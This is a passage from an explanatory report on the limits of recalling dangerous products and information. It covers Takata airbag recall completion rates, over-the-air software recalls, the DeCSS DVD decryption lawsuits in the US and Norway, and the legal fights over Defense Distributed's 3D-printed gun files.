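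Some owners who received the letters did not understand or believe them. In the monitor's interviews, some thought the airbag might merely fail to inflate, or that a seatbelt would keep them safe. Others suspected a scam or a sales pitch. Words like "kill" and "explode" worked better than "defective". Inconvenience was another obstacle, and 40 per cent of owners in a 2018 survey gave it as their main reason for not getting the repair. Although the repair is free, people who need their car for work can lose a day's pay to get it done.

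Manufacturers responded by contacting owners at least once a month, by post, email, phone and social media. They also had DMVs in 18 states, whose names were more trusted, send letters under their own logos. Repairs rose by an average of 219 per cent afterwards. One manufacturer used insurance companies' records to find owners and sent them three rounds of letters. Between 13 and 20 per cent of recipients had the repair after each round, compared with less than 2 per cent when it used registration data.

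In late 2016 the monitor's team began knocking on doors in Houston, looking for owners of high-risk cars. Of the owners they spoke to, 85 per cent booked a repair. Many of these people had probably ignored earlier letters or never received them. The figure excludes owners the canvassers could not find, and in one pilot nearly half of the registration details were wrong.

Mobile repair, in which a technician comes to the owner's home or workplace, made it easier to turn an appointment into a repair. Where it was available, it accounted for 75 per cent of the repairs completed through the monitor's canvassing. One manufacturer took part in two canvassing pilots, and its completion rate was 11 percentage points higher in the one where it offered mobile repair.

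These were mostly before-and-after comparisons, or comparisons between places, and manufacturers often tried several methods at once. Some of the large percentage gains also started from a low base. Postcards from local dealers did 540 per cent better than a manufacturer's standard ones, but the response rate was still no more than about 3 per cent. The combined result of the Takata campaigns is more convincing. Eighteen months after launch, their completion rates were 120 to 200 per cent higher than those for other recalls of vehicles of similar age. By December 2020 the rate across the first ten priority groups was 79 per cent.

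### The owners who did not respond

Even this effort missed some people. Honda made more than 300 attempts to reach the owner of a 2002 Accord recalled in 2011, but the car was never repaired and was later in a fatal crash, according to Claims Journal's *U.S. Confirms Another Honda Death from Faulty Air Bag* (2022). Before another death, Ford sent more than a hundred notices and several text messages, and a canvasser visited the home. Ford told Claims Journal (2022) that its completion rate was 97 per cent.

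Sometimes the manufacturer was trying to reach someone other than the person in danger. In two fatal Honda crashes in 2020 and 2021, the driver who died was not the registered owner. In a 2018 crash, the driver had bought the car less than three months earlier.

Australia temporarily banned the registration of unrepaired vehicles. Because owners had to register a car to keep it legally on the road, the registration office could enforce the recall. The completion rate reached 99.9 per cent. NHTSA credits the ban, but offers no comparison that separates its effect from that of Australia's other measures. It also warns that a similar rule in the United States would burden poorer households most, since they own more of the older cars. On 1 December 2026 the trustee of a compensation fund for Takata victims asked US states and territories to adopt such a rule, but EconoTimes' *Takata Fund Trustee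 Urges States To Require Recall Completion* (2026) named none that had done so.

A more recent airbag problem shows how much a recall depends on good records. By September 2026, NHTSA had linked 11 US deaths to Chinese-made inflators installed in used cars as replacements for the originals, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). NHTSA has banned these inflators, but News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) reports that a search by vehicle identification number may not reveal them. Carmakers' records cover the parts installed at the factory, so they cannot be used to find who has one of these replacements.

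### What a partial recall achieves

A recall can prevent most of the harm from a defect even if many cars are never repaired. If a manufacturer recalls one million cars and repairs 65.8 per cent of them, the NHTSA average, 342,000 defective cars remain on the road. But the expected number of injuries also falls by about 65.8 per cent, because each repair removes one source of danger and the unrepaired cars cannot create new ones.

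This calculation assumes that the repair works, and that the repaired cars were, on average, as dangerous before the repair as the cars that nobody repaired. If *c* is the completion rate and an unrepaired car is *k* times as dangerous as a repaired one used to be, then:

share of the danger remaining = *k*(1 − *c*) / (*c* + *k*(1 − *c*))

When *k* is 1, 34.2 per cent of the danger remains, as before. If the unrepaired cars are three times as dangerous as the repaired cars were before repair, about 61 per cent remains, so repairing two-thirds of the cars has removed only 39 per cent of the danger. If they are a third as dangerous, only 15 per cent remains.

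In the Takata case, age pushed *k* above 1, because old inflators are more likely to burst and old cars are less likely to get repaired. The inflators left on the road also become more dangerous every year. Hot climates raise the risk of bursting too. NHTSA's order put Florida, Texas, California and other hot states in the highest-risk zone, so an unrepaired car in Miami is more urgent to fix than one in Maine.

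The authorities tried to reduce *k* by giving the riskiest cars priority. In October 2015 the completion rate was 29.5 per cent in very humid areas, compared with 22.5 per cent nationally. But CollisionWeek's *CARFAX Reports 6.4 Million Vehicles Need Takata Airbags Replaced* (2024) says that roughly 40 per cent of the vehicles still unrepaired that year were in the hottest and most humid states.

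The record of deaths is also mixed. NHTSA had confirmed 18 US deaths by January 2021, when about a quarter of the recalled airbags were still unaccounted for. It had confirmed another nine by May 2024, a faster pace than before, even though far fewer defective airbags were in use. The ageing of the remaining inflators is a plausible reason, although the numbers are small and confirmation can come long after a crash. Between May 2024 and December 2026, the total rose by only one, to 28.

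The recall surely prevented deaths, but it is hard to say how many. If the other three-quarters of the airbags had still been on the road and been as dangerous as the remaining quarter, there would have been about 36 deaths instead of nine. That probably overstates the benefit, because the remaining airbags were in older cars, and owners would have scrapped some of the others anyway.

Scrapping old cars continues to reduce the danger, even when owners don't respond to recall notices. The vehicle-history company CARFAX counted 6.4 million unrepaired vehicles in May 2024 and 5.7 million (Carrier Management, 2025) in April 2025. By July 2026 the count had fallen to 4.8 million, partly because old cars were going out of use.

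Takata inflators that contain a drying agent are now ageing too. In November 2026 Honda and Toyota recalled about 1.1 million US vehicles with these inflators, after tests and computer models suggested that the propellant could degrade. This time the manufacturers acted before any of the inflators had burst, according to Claims Journal's *Honda, Toyota Recalling 1.6 Million Vehicles Over Takata Airbag Rupture Risk* (2026). Honda limited its recall to vehicles originally sold or registered in 14 hot or humid states and territories. Toyota did not expect its replacement parts until early 2027.

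### Repairs over the air

Manufacturers can now carry out some recalls by sending new software to a car over its data connection, so the owner doesn't have to take the car anywhere. They don't need the owner's current address because they have a link to the car itself, much as the provider of a hosted AI model keeps control of the servers.

Manufacturers now commonly use over-the-air updates as all or part of the remedy in a recall. Between 2021 and 2025, such recalls covered about 21 million vehicles, counting a vehicle each time it was recalled. In 2024 they covered 6.8 million, nearly a quarter of all vehicles recalled that year, and Tesla accounted for 5.1 million of the 6.8 million. In 2025 they covered 4.4 million, and Ford had the largest share.

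Completion rates can be very high. A 2022 Tesla recall of 1,096,762 cars was 99.3 per cent complete after eight quarters, according to NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*. That left fewer than 8,000 cars unrepaired, whereas the average rate of 65.8 per cent would have left about 375,000. The list doesn't give the type of repair, but this was almost certainly an over-the-air recall, since Tesla had 3.7 million cars in such recalls that year. Tesla's five largest recalls on the list reached at least 96.5 per cent, while the seven smaller ones, which probably included more physical repairs, ranged from 69 to 89 per cent.

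Tesla's cars are also fairly new, so the 87 per cent repair rate typical of young vehicles is a fairer comparison than the average for all ages. The software recall still did better, leaving about one car in 140 unrepaired, compared with roughly one in eight young vehicles in general. But this method works only for faults that software can correct, such as those in how windows or warning lights behave. Someone has to remove a Takata inflator by hand.

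## DeCSS: the DVD decryption program

Unlike Tesla, which could reach its cars remotely, the film studios had no connection to the computers of people who downloaded DeCSS, so from late 1999 they tried to stop websites from offering it. They won the main American case at trial and on appeal, but the program remained easy to find throughout.

### What the scrambling system protected

The studios feared piracy, so they agreed to release films on DVD only after two electronics companies had developed the Content Scramble System (CSS), which encrypts the film on the disc. A machine can play the disc only if it has the decryption method and the right keys, which are strings of digits. The first DVDs went on sale in 1997. By August 2000, more than five million US households had a player, according to a New York federal trial judge's ruling in *Universal City Studios, Inc., et al. v. Shawn C. Reimerdes,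 et al* (Kaplan, 2000).

The keys let the industry control who could make DVD players. Manufacturers could get the keys only with a licence, which the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA) came to administer. The licence was cheap, but it required manufacturers to keep their keys secret and build players that would play films without copying them. These terms did not suit Linux, a free operating system whose developers publish their code for anyone to inspect. In the autumn of 1999, no licensed software could play DVDs on a Linux computer.

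CSS was also weak. When the industry designed it, US export law limited encryption keys to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. An expert found that design flaws cut the real protection to 16 bits, or 65,536 possibilities, according to a Norwegian appeal court's ruling, *The Norwegian DVD case* (Skjæggestad, Stavang and colleagues, 2003).

DeCSS ran on Windows and saved a decrypted copy of a film to the user's hard drive. The studios' expert used it to decrypt a shop-bought disc of *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The result looked virtually identical to the original, and the user could copy it like any other file.

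### The first three weeks

Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, created DeCSS with two people he knew only online. One of them had extracted keys from a licensed software player made by Xing Technology, which had protected them poorly. Johansen wrote the part that let people with no special knowledge of computers use the program. He posted DeCSS on 6 October 1999.

By mistake he also posted the source code, the version of a program that people can read and edit. He had wanted to keep it secret because he feared that the industry would withdraw Xing's keys and DeCSS would stop working. He took the source code down the same day, but a programmer named Brian Demsky had already downloaded it and went on to write a program that identified more keys. On 25 October someone posted the source code anonymously to a mailing list for Linux developers. Another programmer, Frank Stevenson, downloaded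 it that day and later wrote a program that needed no player keys.

Withdrawing Xing's keys was the closest thing the industry had to a recall. It might have disabled DeCSS without anyone having to find its users, though presumably only for new discs, since nobody could alter discs already sold. Within three weeks, the opportunity to do this had largely passed. The film industry's lawyers did not learn about DeCSS until 25 October.

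### Letters, lawsuits and copies

The lawyers began by writing to website operators and internet providers. The table shows the main legal steps alongside the number of known sources. The 1999 figures come from the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), and the July 2000 figure comes from Kaplan. The last figure is an estimate by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group that defended some of the people who posted DeCSS.

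| Date | Legal step | Known sources of DeCSS |
|---|---|---|
| November 1999 | The film industry sends 66 letters | About 25 of the 66 sites come down |
| Late December 1999 | The DVD CCA sues in California | About 93 web pages still post the program or link to it |
| July 2000 | A preliminary injunction is in force in New York | One magazine's website links to nearly 500 sites |
| January 2004 | The DVD CCA drops its California suit | Hundreds of sites, possibly thousands |

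These figures measure different things, and a link may lead to a site that no longer has the file. Nobody counted the copies on people's own disks. Still, the number of public sources clearly grew while the industry was sending letters and winning court orders.

The California lawsuit made some programmers angry enough to spread the code. On 28 December, people came to the courthouse with diskettes and fliers that supposedly contained it. Others held contests for the best ways to distribute it. Supporters made T-shirts with parts of the code printed on the back, though these were more useful as a protest than as a way to distribute the program.

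In January 2000 eight studios sued in New York under a different law. The main defendant was Eric Corley, who published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*. In November 1999 he had posted an article about DeCSS, the program itself and a list of other sites that offered it on the magazine's website. Two other defendants settled that spring and agreed never to post DeCSS or link to it, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Universal v. Reimerdes* (2009).

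On 20 January Kaplan issued a preliminary injunction that barred the defendants from posting the program. Corley took it down but kept the list of links, and he urged readers worldwide to mirror the files. The order did not cover links, because the studios had not asked for that in their written motion. Kaplan accepted that Corley had complied with the order's wording, but described his conduct as a deliberate effort to defeat its purpose. After a trial, he issued a permanent injunction in August 2000 that covered both posting and linking. A federal appeal court upheld it on 28 November 2001.

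### Code as speech and as a tool

The studios relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA), which prohibits offering the public any technology designed mainly to get around a measure that controls access to copyrighted work. Because the law applies to suppliers, the studios did not have to prove that anyone had used Corley's copy to pirate a film. It also did not matter whether Johansen had written DeCSS to help Linux users.

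Corley's lawyers argued at first that the Act covered only locks that "effectively" control access, and that CSS was too weak to qualify. Kaplan replied that, on this reading, the law would protect only unbreakable locks, which do not need legal protection. An exception for reverse engineering (working out how a product functions by taking it apart) did not apply to Corley either, because he had copied the program from someone else's site.

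His main defence was the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech. The courts agreed that code is speech, because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. In the appeal ruling, *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley*, Newman (2001) reasoned that a recipe is still speech even though the reader needs an oven to use it. But a cook must understand a recipe and do the work before it has any effect, whereas someone who understands none of a program can run it by clicking a mouse. Newman therefore distinguished between what DeCSS could tell a human reader and what it made a computer do, and held that the government could regulate its function.

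This distinction determined how strictly the courts examined the DMCA. If a law restricts speech because of its message, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means available. If the restriction is only a side effect, the law must serve a substantial interest and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The courts applied the less strict test because Congress had wanted to prevent unauthorized decryption, regardless of what DeCSS might teach a programmer. Newman compared the case to a ban on selling skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be valid even if some of the keys had slogans on them.

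One objection is that a program harms nobody until a person chooses to use it. In an article that Kaplan discusses, Lee Tien argued that a program's "function" is a stand-in for harm that other people might do later. Kaplan agreed with that description but thought the link to the harm was close enough. He wrote that once a program like DeCSS was on the internet, it was only rational to assume that people would use it.

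To explain why, Kaplan compared two kinds of epidemic. If people fall ill because they drink from a poisoned well, closing the well ends the outbreak. Copyright owners could once stop piracy in much the same way, by tracing illegal books back to a printing press. A contagious disease keeps spreading after doctors find the first patient, because each new patient can infect others. DeCSS spread the same way, since everyone who received it could pass on a perfect copy. Kaplan noted that sick people usually want a cure, but people who had DeCSS had no reason to come forward.

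Kaplan called his ruling on the DMCA very narrow. It applied to programs that break access controls on copyrighted works, where there was no other practical way to prevent infringement and the government was concerned with the program's function rather than any message. Courts have continued to work out how far the First Amendment protects code. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out a test in 2026 in a case about gun files.

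Kaplan was also cautious about links, because the web depends on them. A court could forbid a link only if there was clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible knew the program was on the other site, knew that it was unlawful to offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it. He expected the ban to matter most for links to foreign sites, which the studios might not be able to sue in the United States. An American court could at least order a popular American website to stop linking to them.

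### The argument that an injunction was futile

Corley's side also argued that an injunction would achieve nothing because DeCSS was already all over the internet, and compared an injunction to locking a barn door after the horse had gone. Kaplan admitted this possibility had troubled him, but he rejected the argument.

Kaplan's main concern was that if wide copying were a defence, anyone who expected an injunction would be wise to get other people to copy the file first. Corley had encouraged others to mirror DeCSS. Kaplan also said that a court should concentrate on the defendant before it, and that it can forbid someone to burn a pasture even if a wildfire is already heading that way. Corley's site had many visitors, and on any day it might supply DeCSS to someone who did not yet have it. Kaplan also hoped that the ruling would discourage others.

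This is a convincing reason not to let Corley continue, but much weaker evidence that the injunction would protect films. Kaplan's own comparison with contagion implies that removing one source achieves little once there are hundreds of others. The injunction's practical benefit depended on how many people would have got DeCSS through *2600* but would not have looked elsewhere, which nobody measured. Deterrence is also hard to assess, because nobody knows how many more sites would have posted the program without the ruling. If EFF's estimate is right, people were still willing to post it on at least hundreds of sites more than two years after the appeal.

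### The trade-secret case in California

The DVD CCA had sued in California on 27 December 1999, 82 days after Johansen first posted DeCSS. It named the operator of every offending site it could identify and claimed that they were revealing its trade secrets. One of them was Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user in San Francisco who had learned about the program on Slashdot, a news site popular with programmers.

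In California, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because it is not generally known and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The trial judge decided that CSS still qualified, despite the copies online. Otherwise, he reasoned, people who stole secrets would have good reason to publish them as quickly and widely as possible. On 21 January 2000 he ordered the defendants to stop posting DeCSS but refused to ban links, because he thought such a ban would be too broad and burdensome.

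Bunner appealed and won on free-speech grounds. In August 2003 the California Supreme Court reversed that decision in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), holding that the injunction did not violate his right to free speech if the trade-secret claim was sound. The judges only assumed that it was, and left the lower court to decide whether CSS was still secret. Stanford CIS (2003) reported that they described their decision as "quite limited". Justice Moreno agreed that courts could sometimes issue such injunctions, but in a separate opinion in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n, Inc. v. Bunner* he called the claim against Bunner "patently without merit".

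In January 2004 the DVD CCA withdrew the suit, saying it was pursuing other strategies against piracy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DVD Group Drops Lawsuit*. The California Court of Appeal decided to rule anyway, because the same issue could arise again and escape review. In February it reversed the injunction.

The court allowed that a secret posted online may keep its protection if the publication is obscure, brief or limited enough that the people who could profit from it do not learn the secret. But programmers had been openly discussing how to crack CSS since July 1999, so DeCSS had a worldwide audience waiting for it. In the first week of November, online news magazines told readers that they could download it for free. Hundreds of sites had posted DeCSS by the time the DVD CCA sued, and an order against revealing the secret could not protect it if it was already widely known.

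The DVD CCA also had no evidence of when Bunner first posted the program, and none of the 66 letters listed in the court record had gone to him. It therefore could not show that CSS was still secret when he posted the program.

The judges were uneasy that, under their ruling, someone anonymous or without money to pay damages could destroy a valuable trade secret for good and leave nobody to hold responsible. They also stressed that they were ruling on a preliminary injunction and a limited record. Because the DVD CCA had dropped the case, no trial settled whether Bunner had revealed a trade secret.

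The spread of copies undermined the trade-secret claim in California but was no defence in New York. Trade-secret law protects only information that is still secret, whereas the DMCA forbids a person to supply a decryption tool even if many others are supplying it. A company that relies on secrecy therefore has to act before a file spreads, and in this case a delay of 82 days was too long.

The DVD CCA could not bring everyone who published DeCSS before a California court. Matthew Pavlovich, who lived in Texas, had also published the program, but the California Supreme Court ruled that he did not have to stand trial in California, as EFF's *DVD-CCA v. Bunner and DVD-CCA v. Pavlovich* explains.

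### Johansen's trials in Norway

Norwegian prosecutors charged Johansen with gaining unlawful access to data, after a complaint from the film industry and the DVD CCA. They asked for a suspended 90-day jail sentence. An Oslo court acquitted him in January 2003, and the appeal court acquitted him again on 22 December. On 5 January 2004 the prosecutors confirmed that they would not appeal to Norway's Supreme Court, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004).

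Johansen had bought his DVDs legally and was entitled to watch them. The appeal court decided that he could also copy them for private use, partly because discs scratch easily. It held that a notice on the cover forbidding copies could not remove that right. The court also found the reverse engineering of the Xing player lawful.

The prosecutors argued that Johansen had helped others break the law, but they did not prove that anyone had used DeCSS to copy illegally obtained films. The court accepted that people might misuse the program, but did not convict him on that basis because the program also had a lawful use (Rieber-Mohn, 2004, *Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case*). Kaplan had reached the opposite result on much the same program because the DMCA made it unlawful to offer DeCSS whatever its other uses. An American injunction could stop Corley from posting the program, but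 Johansen, its principal author, had committed no crime in Norway.

### Did the studios suffer the harm they predicted?

The studios' legal campaign failed to stop the supply of DeCSS, and they could not retrieve the copies. They could not trace most of the people who had the program. Many of those they reached refused to cooperate, and some copied it because of the lawsuits. But the studios' real aim was to protect their income from films.

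The DVD Copy Control Association told the California court that the piracy DeCSS allowed would be "fatal to the DVD video format". Judge Kaplan wrote that the program threatened to injure or destroy the studios' ability to sell films on DVD, and that the damage was probably incalculable.

Figures from Warner Brothers suggest that this did not happen in the first few years. At the time of Kaplan's judgment in 2000, DVDs brought in about 35 per cent of Warner's home-video revenue, and home video about 40 per cent of its income from film distribution, so DVDs accounted for roughly 14 per cent of that income. In December 2003 Skjæggestad and colleagues reported, apparently from a Warner Home Video witness's evidence, that video and DVD made up 60 per cent of the company's income and that DVD was 80 per cent of that share, or 48 per cent of the company's income.

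These figures are shares of income rather than sales, they come from one studio, and the two courts may not have used exactly the same measure. They also cannot show how many more discs Warner would have sold without DeCSS. But they are hard to reconcile with a collapse of the DVD format, and DeCSS was freely available throughout the period.

One reason may be that copying films was still inconvenient. The Norwegian court calculated that sending an uncompressed film over an ISDN (digital telephone) line in 1999 would have taken about 12 days. A DVD burner cost around 20,000 kroner, or nearly $3,000 at the 2003 exchange rate. Commercial pirates did not need DeCSS because they had equipment that could copy a disc with its encryption intact.

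Kaplan was more worried, because people could compress a film to fit on a blank CD that cost about a dollar. The studios' expert needed 10 to 20 hours to match the sound to the pictures, but had to do this only once for each film. The expert then exchanged a film with a stranger in a chat room in about six hours. An industry investigator downloaded between five and ten films that had come from DVDs, and advertisements for decrypted films became common soon after DeCSS appeared. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence of anyone decrypting a particular film with DeCSS and sending it over the internet, but Kaplan ruled that they needed to prove only a threat of harm. He also expected the problem to grow as connections became faster. The Warner figures are too early to test that prediction.

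Removing every copy of DeCSS might not have helped much, because other programs could also break CSS. In 2000 Kaplan found that DeCSS worked on more discs than competing programs, but by the end of the Norwegian case it was only one of many that could break CSS, according to CRN's *Norwegian Police Won't Appeal Acquittal Of 'DVD Jon'*.

The New York rulings may have had more effect on companies that wanted to sell decryption openly. A company has an address, customers and money to lose, so it is easier to sue than hundreds of volunteers. In January 2004 the studios were using the DMCA against 321 Studios, a software company near St. Louis that sold DVD-copying products. The law gave the studios a way to attack commercial products, but the appeal ruling had not been enough to keep such products off the market. Even licensed manufacturers did not always obey the industry's rules. Their licence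 did not allow players to ignore the regional codes that the studios used to control where people could play a DVD, but by 2003 Norwegians could buy licensed players that did.

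## The Defense Distributed gun files

Defense Distributed posted files for the Liberator, a plastic pistol that people can make with a 3D printer (a machine that builds solid objects from digital designs). The US State Department moved against the files three days later with a letter to Defense Distributed, whereas the film industry's lawyers had taken almost three weeks to learn about DeCSS. Defense Distributed took the files down almost at once, but they were still in circulation 13 years later.

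### The first week

Cody Wilson, a law student in Texas, founded Defense Distributed to spread designs for guns that people could make themselves. The group began posting files for gun parts in 2012 and added the Liberator, a single-shot pistol, on 5 May 2013. The pistol has no serial number, so police cannot trace it. Americans could legally make one for their own use, according to an appeal ruling in a lawsuit the group later brought, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (Davis, 2016).

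On 8 May the State Department told the group that it might have broken arms export rules and must remove the files from public access until officials had reviewed them. The department listed 12 files and implied that everything else on the site was also under review, Popular Science reported. Wilson said the group would clear its own servers, but that removing the data from public access "might be an impossible standard", according to Motherboard. Memmott reported in *After 100,000+ Downloads, Group With 3-D Gun Plans Goes Dark* that the group then announced on Twitter that its site had "gone dark".

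A member of Defense Distributed gave the figure of 100,000 downloads in two days to a Forbes reporter, whose story appears in Reason's *3-D Printed Gun's Blueprints Downloaded 100,000 Times Already*. Wilson repeated it to Popular Science and concluded, "we win". He had an obvious interest in reporting a large number, and nobody outside the group seems to have checked the figure. Later figures are larger but no more reliable. A dissenting judge in the 2016 case put the downloads at "hundreds of thousands". The group's lawyers refer to millions in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026), but they count all the group's files and include a second release in 2018.

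Many of the first downloads went through Mega, a file-hosting company in New Zealand. Mega deleted the file, and its chief executive told NBR that the company would help identify the people who had downloaded it if a court with jurisdiction ordered it to. So some of the first recipients might have been traceable, though not anyone they had passed the file to.

Files were harder to remove from The Pirate Bay, a site that helps users share files directly with one another, because its users held the copies. Within days, people had uploaded the Liberator there several times and downloaded it thousands of times, according to HuffPost's *3D-Printed Guns Are Now On Pirate Bay For Download*. Davis found in 2016 that all the files Defense Distributed had taken down were still available on such sites.

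### Why posting a file counted as an export

No federal law expressly prohibited publishing gun designs. The State Department relied instead on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976, which lets the President control exports of weapons and related "technical data", such as plans and instructions. Under the department's regulations, a person exported this data by disclosing it to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Foreigners can open a public website, so officials argued that posting the files was an export and that Defense Distributed needed approval first. The maximum penalty for a deliberate violation was 20 years in prison.

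A publisher who was unsure whether the rules covered a file could ask the department. The department was supposed to decide within 45 days, but Defense Distributed waited nearly two years. The department decided that six of the original files and several new ones were subject to export control, according to Lawfare.

The export rules were poorly suited to restricting online publication. Davis accepted that Defense Distributed could lawfully have published the files if access had been limited to US citizens. Judge Edith Jones, who dissented, pointed out that the government let people circulate the same information at American trade shows and libraries, where foreigners could also see it. She added that in nearly 40 years the department had never used these controls against anyone for posting files online.

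### Permanence as a reason to stop publication

Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, sued the State Department in May 2015. They argued that the approval requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that forbids publication until an official permits it. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction to let them post files while the case continued, but the trial judge refused. In September 2016 the appeals court upheld that decision by two votes to one.

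Davis did not decide whether the files were protected speech. He compared the harm from two possible mistakes. If the court refused the injunction and Defense Distributed later won, the company would have temporarily lost its right to publish. If the court granted it and the government later won, any files the company had posted in the meantime "would remain online essentially forever". He favoured the government because the second harm would be permanent.

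The company replied that this was absurd, because people could already get its files from the Pirate Bay. Davis answered that the company also planned to release new files, including some for making rifle parts on a computer-controlled milling machine. His argument is persuasive for the unpublished files, but it gives hardly any reason to keep the Liberator off the company's website, since that permanent loss had already happened.

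The same comparison would favour a temporary ban whenever officials can point to a serious danger, because almost anything posted online may stay there. Jones complained that the majority had accepted "a rote incantation of national security". She also noted that even a brief loss of free-speech rights counts as irreparable harm, and this one had already lasted more than three years. The full appeal court voted nine to five against rehearing the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in January 2018.

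### Five days in July 2018

The trial judge then encouraged the two sides to settle, and they signed an agreement on 29 June 2018. Blackman (2020) gives a detailed account of what followed in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*, but he was one of the company's lawyers and not a neutral source. The State Department agreed to propose a permanent change to its rules and to permit the files in the meantime. It also agreed to give Defense Distributed written approval to release them and to confirm that any American could use and share them. The department explained that the Justice Department had expected the government to lose on free-speech grounds.

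Three gun-control groups tried to block the settlement. The judge turned them down on the afternoon of Friday 27 July, and the government issued the approval within 90 minutes. Wilson had planned to publish on 1 August, but he posted ten files that evening, all of which had been online elsewhere for years. He hoped that publishing early would defeat any argument that a court could still prevent the harm. When Pennsylvania's lawyers asked a judge to stop the release two days later, Blackman told them they were too late.

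Eight states and the District of Columbia sued the State Department and Defense Distributed in Seattle on 30 July, and the next day Judge Robert Lasnik issued a temporary restraining order. The company took the files down after five days online, but people had already downloaded them thousands of times. Eleven more states later joined the case.

On 27 August Lasnik replaced the temporary order with a preliminary injunction. According to Mealey's (2018), he found that the states would probably succeed in showing that the government had lifted the restrictions without following the required procedure. The states could therefore win without proving that the files had led to any crime.

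Other people responded to the July order by posting the files. CodeIsFreeSpeech.com put up eight sets and reported more than 100,000 hits by six o'clock the next morning, according to a Washington Times story that the Firearms Policy Coalition reposted. The coalition's president guessed that hundreds of thousands of people now had the files. The number of hits doesn't show how many people downloaded them, and both figures came from campaigners who wanted the order to look futile. But the reaction resembled the protests over DeCSS, when a lawsuit made volunteers keen to spread the code.

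The injunction also left a legal way to supply the files, because the export rules did not stop an American company from sending data to Americans. Reints (2018), in *3D-Printed Gun Maker to Sell Blueprints Online, Despite Lawsuits*, reported that Defense Distributed began selling its designs the day after the ruling. Until November it took orders on its website and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. The company at least needed a delivery address for each customer, which it had not needed when anyone could download the files from a link.

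### Control passes to the Commerce Department

When the government settled the case in 2018, it was already planning to move export control of most civilian guns, and the data about them, from the State Department to the Commerce Department. As Blackman notes, Commerce does not normally require a licence to export information that is already public. If that rule had applied without exception, anyone could have posted the Liberator's files without a licence.

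Commerce made an exception in its final rule, published in January 2020. A publisher needs an export licence to post a file online if a 3D printer or similar machine can use the file directly to make a gun or its frame or receiver, the main part that federal law regulates. The exception depends on how much work remains for the user. According to Blackman, only one of the ten files that Wilson posted in July 2018, the one for the original Liberator, could be used to print a gun.

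The states objected to this transfer too. Lasnik had struck down the State Department's 2018 permission in November 2019, and in March 2020 he stopped the department from giving up control of the gun files. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order in April 2021 because it held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decision to remove an item from the State Department's list. Commerce then took over, and its rule still treats posting a ready-to-print file as an export.

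### New Jersey's statute

An export rule is aimed at foreigners, so it protects Americans from home-made guns only incidentally. New Jersey wanted to keep the files from its own residents. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed under state negligence and public nuisance laws unless it stopped publishing the files for use in New Jersey. Blackman and Flores say he also urged the company's internet providers to drop it as a customer, which would have affected its whole website, not just visitors from New Jersey.

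In November 2018 New Jersey passed a statute that made it a crime to print a gun or gun part without being registered or licensed as a manufacturer. The same statute made it a crime to distribute digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make one, if the recipient is in New Jersey and is not registered or licensed as a manufacturer. Its definition of "distribute" covers sharing a file for free or advertising it.

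Unlike the export rules, this statute covers a file that one American sends to another, whether or not the sender is in New Jersey. But neither part makes it a crime to keep a file already downloaded.

Defense Distributed put its files back online in 2020 with limits on who could get them. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, describes how the company screens visitors and sends files by encrypted transfer. It excludes people outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. New Jersey had therefore changed how a Texas publisher dealt with the state's residents without having to win a trial.

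### When does code count as speech?

The company had sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas in July 2018, and courts disagreed for years about where to hear the case. A Texas judge transferred it to New Jersey in 2021. The Fifth Circuit, the appeal court for Texas, ruled that he should not have transferred it, but the New Jersey court refused to send it back. The New Jersey court dismissed the complaint in 2023, and the Third Circuit, the appeal court for New Jersey, upheld the dismissal on 12 February 2026.

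Krause's opinion depends on the difference between speech that the First Amendment covers and speech that it protects. The government must justify a restriction under the amendment only if the amendment covers the restricted activity, and even then courts may uphold the restriction. In the New York DeCSS case, for example, the appeals court treated the program as speech but upheld the ban.

Defense Distributed argued that the First Amendment covers all computer code. Krause disagreed, because code can be purely functional. She accepted that programmers use code to exchange ideas, but wrote that the capacity to communicate is not enough. Robbing a bank would teach someone how to rob one, for example, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. An earlier appeal ruling, *Junger v. Daley*, had compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate.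 Krause rejected the comparison because playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task that expresses nothing.

A person who claims the amendment's protection must therefore show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. Krause listed five things that a court should consider:

1. What kind of code is it? (It may be source code, for example, or object code, which is meant for machines.)
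2. How do people use it in practice?
3. Who is communicating with whom, or with what?
4. What is the code for?
5. What, if anything, does it communicate?

Under this test, the same gun file might be covered in one setting but not in another. An engineer who posts it for other engineers to study and criticise the design would have a fairly good claim, while a supplier whose customers only print it would have a much weaker one. The same distinction could matter for AI model weights, which computers can run but hardly anyone can read.

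Defense Distributed's complaint failed for two reasons. First, it did not identify which files New Jersey's law restricted. It listed many formats and described some items only as "files concerning" the Liberator. Krause observed that a file containing the pistol's history could fit that description, though the statute does not cover histories. Some of the other items were plain-text notes about federal gun laws, which can't be used to print a gun.

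Second, even if the statute did restrict some of the files, the company had not explained in its complaint how they expressed anything. It had asserted that each file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract". The court wanted facts about what the files contained and how people used them. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these facts, but the company chose to appeal without changing its complaint.

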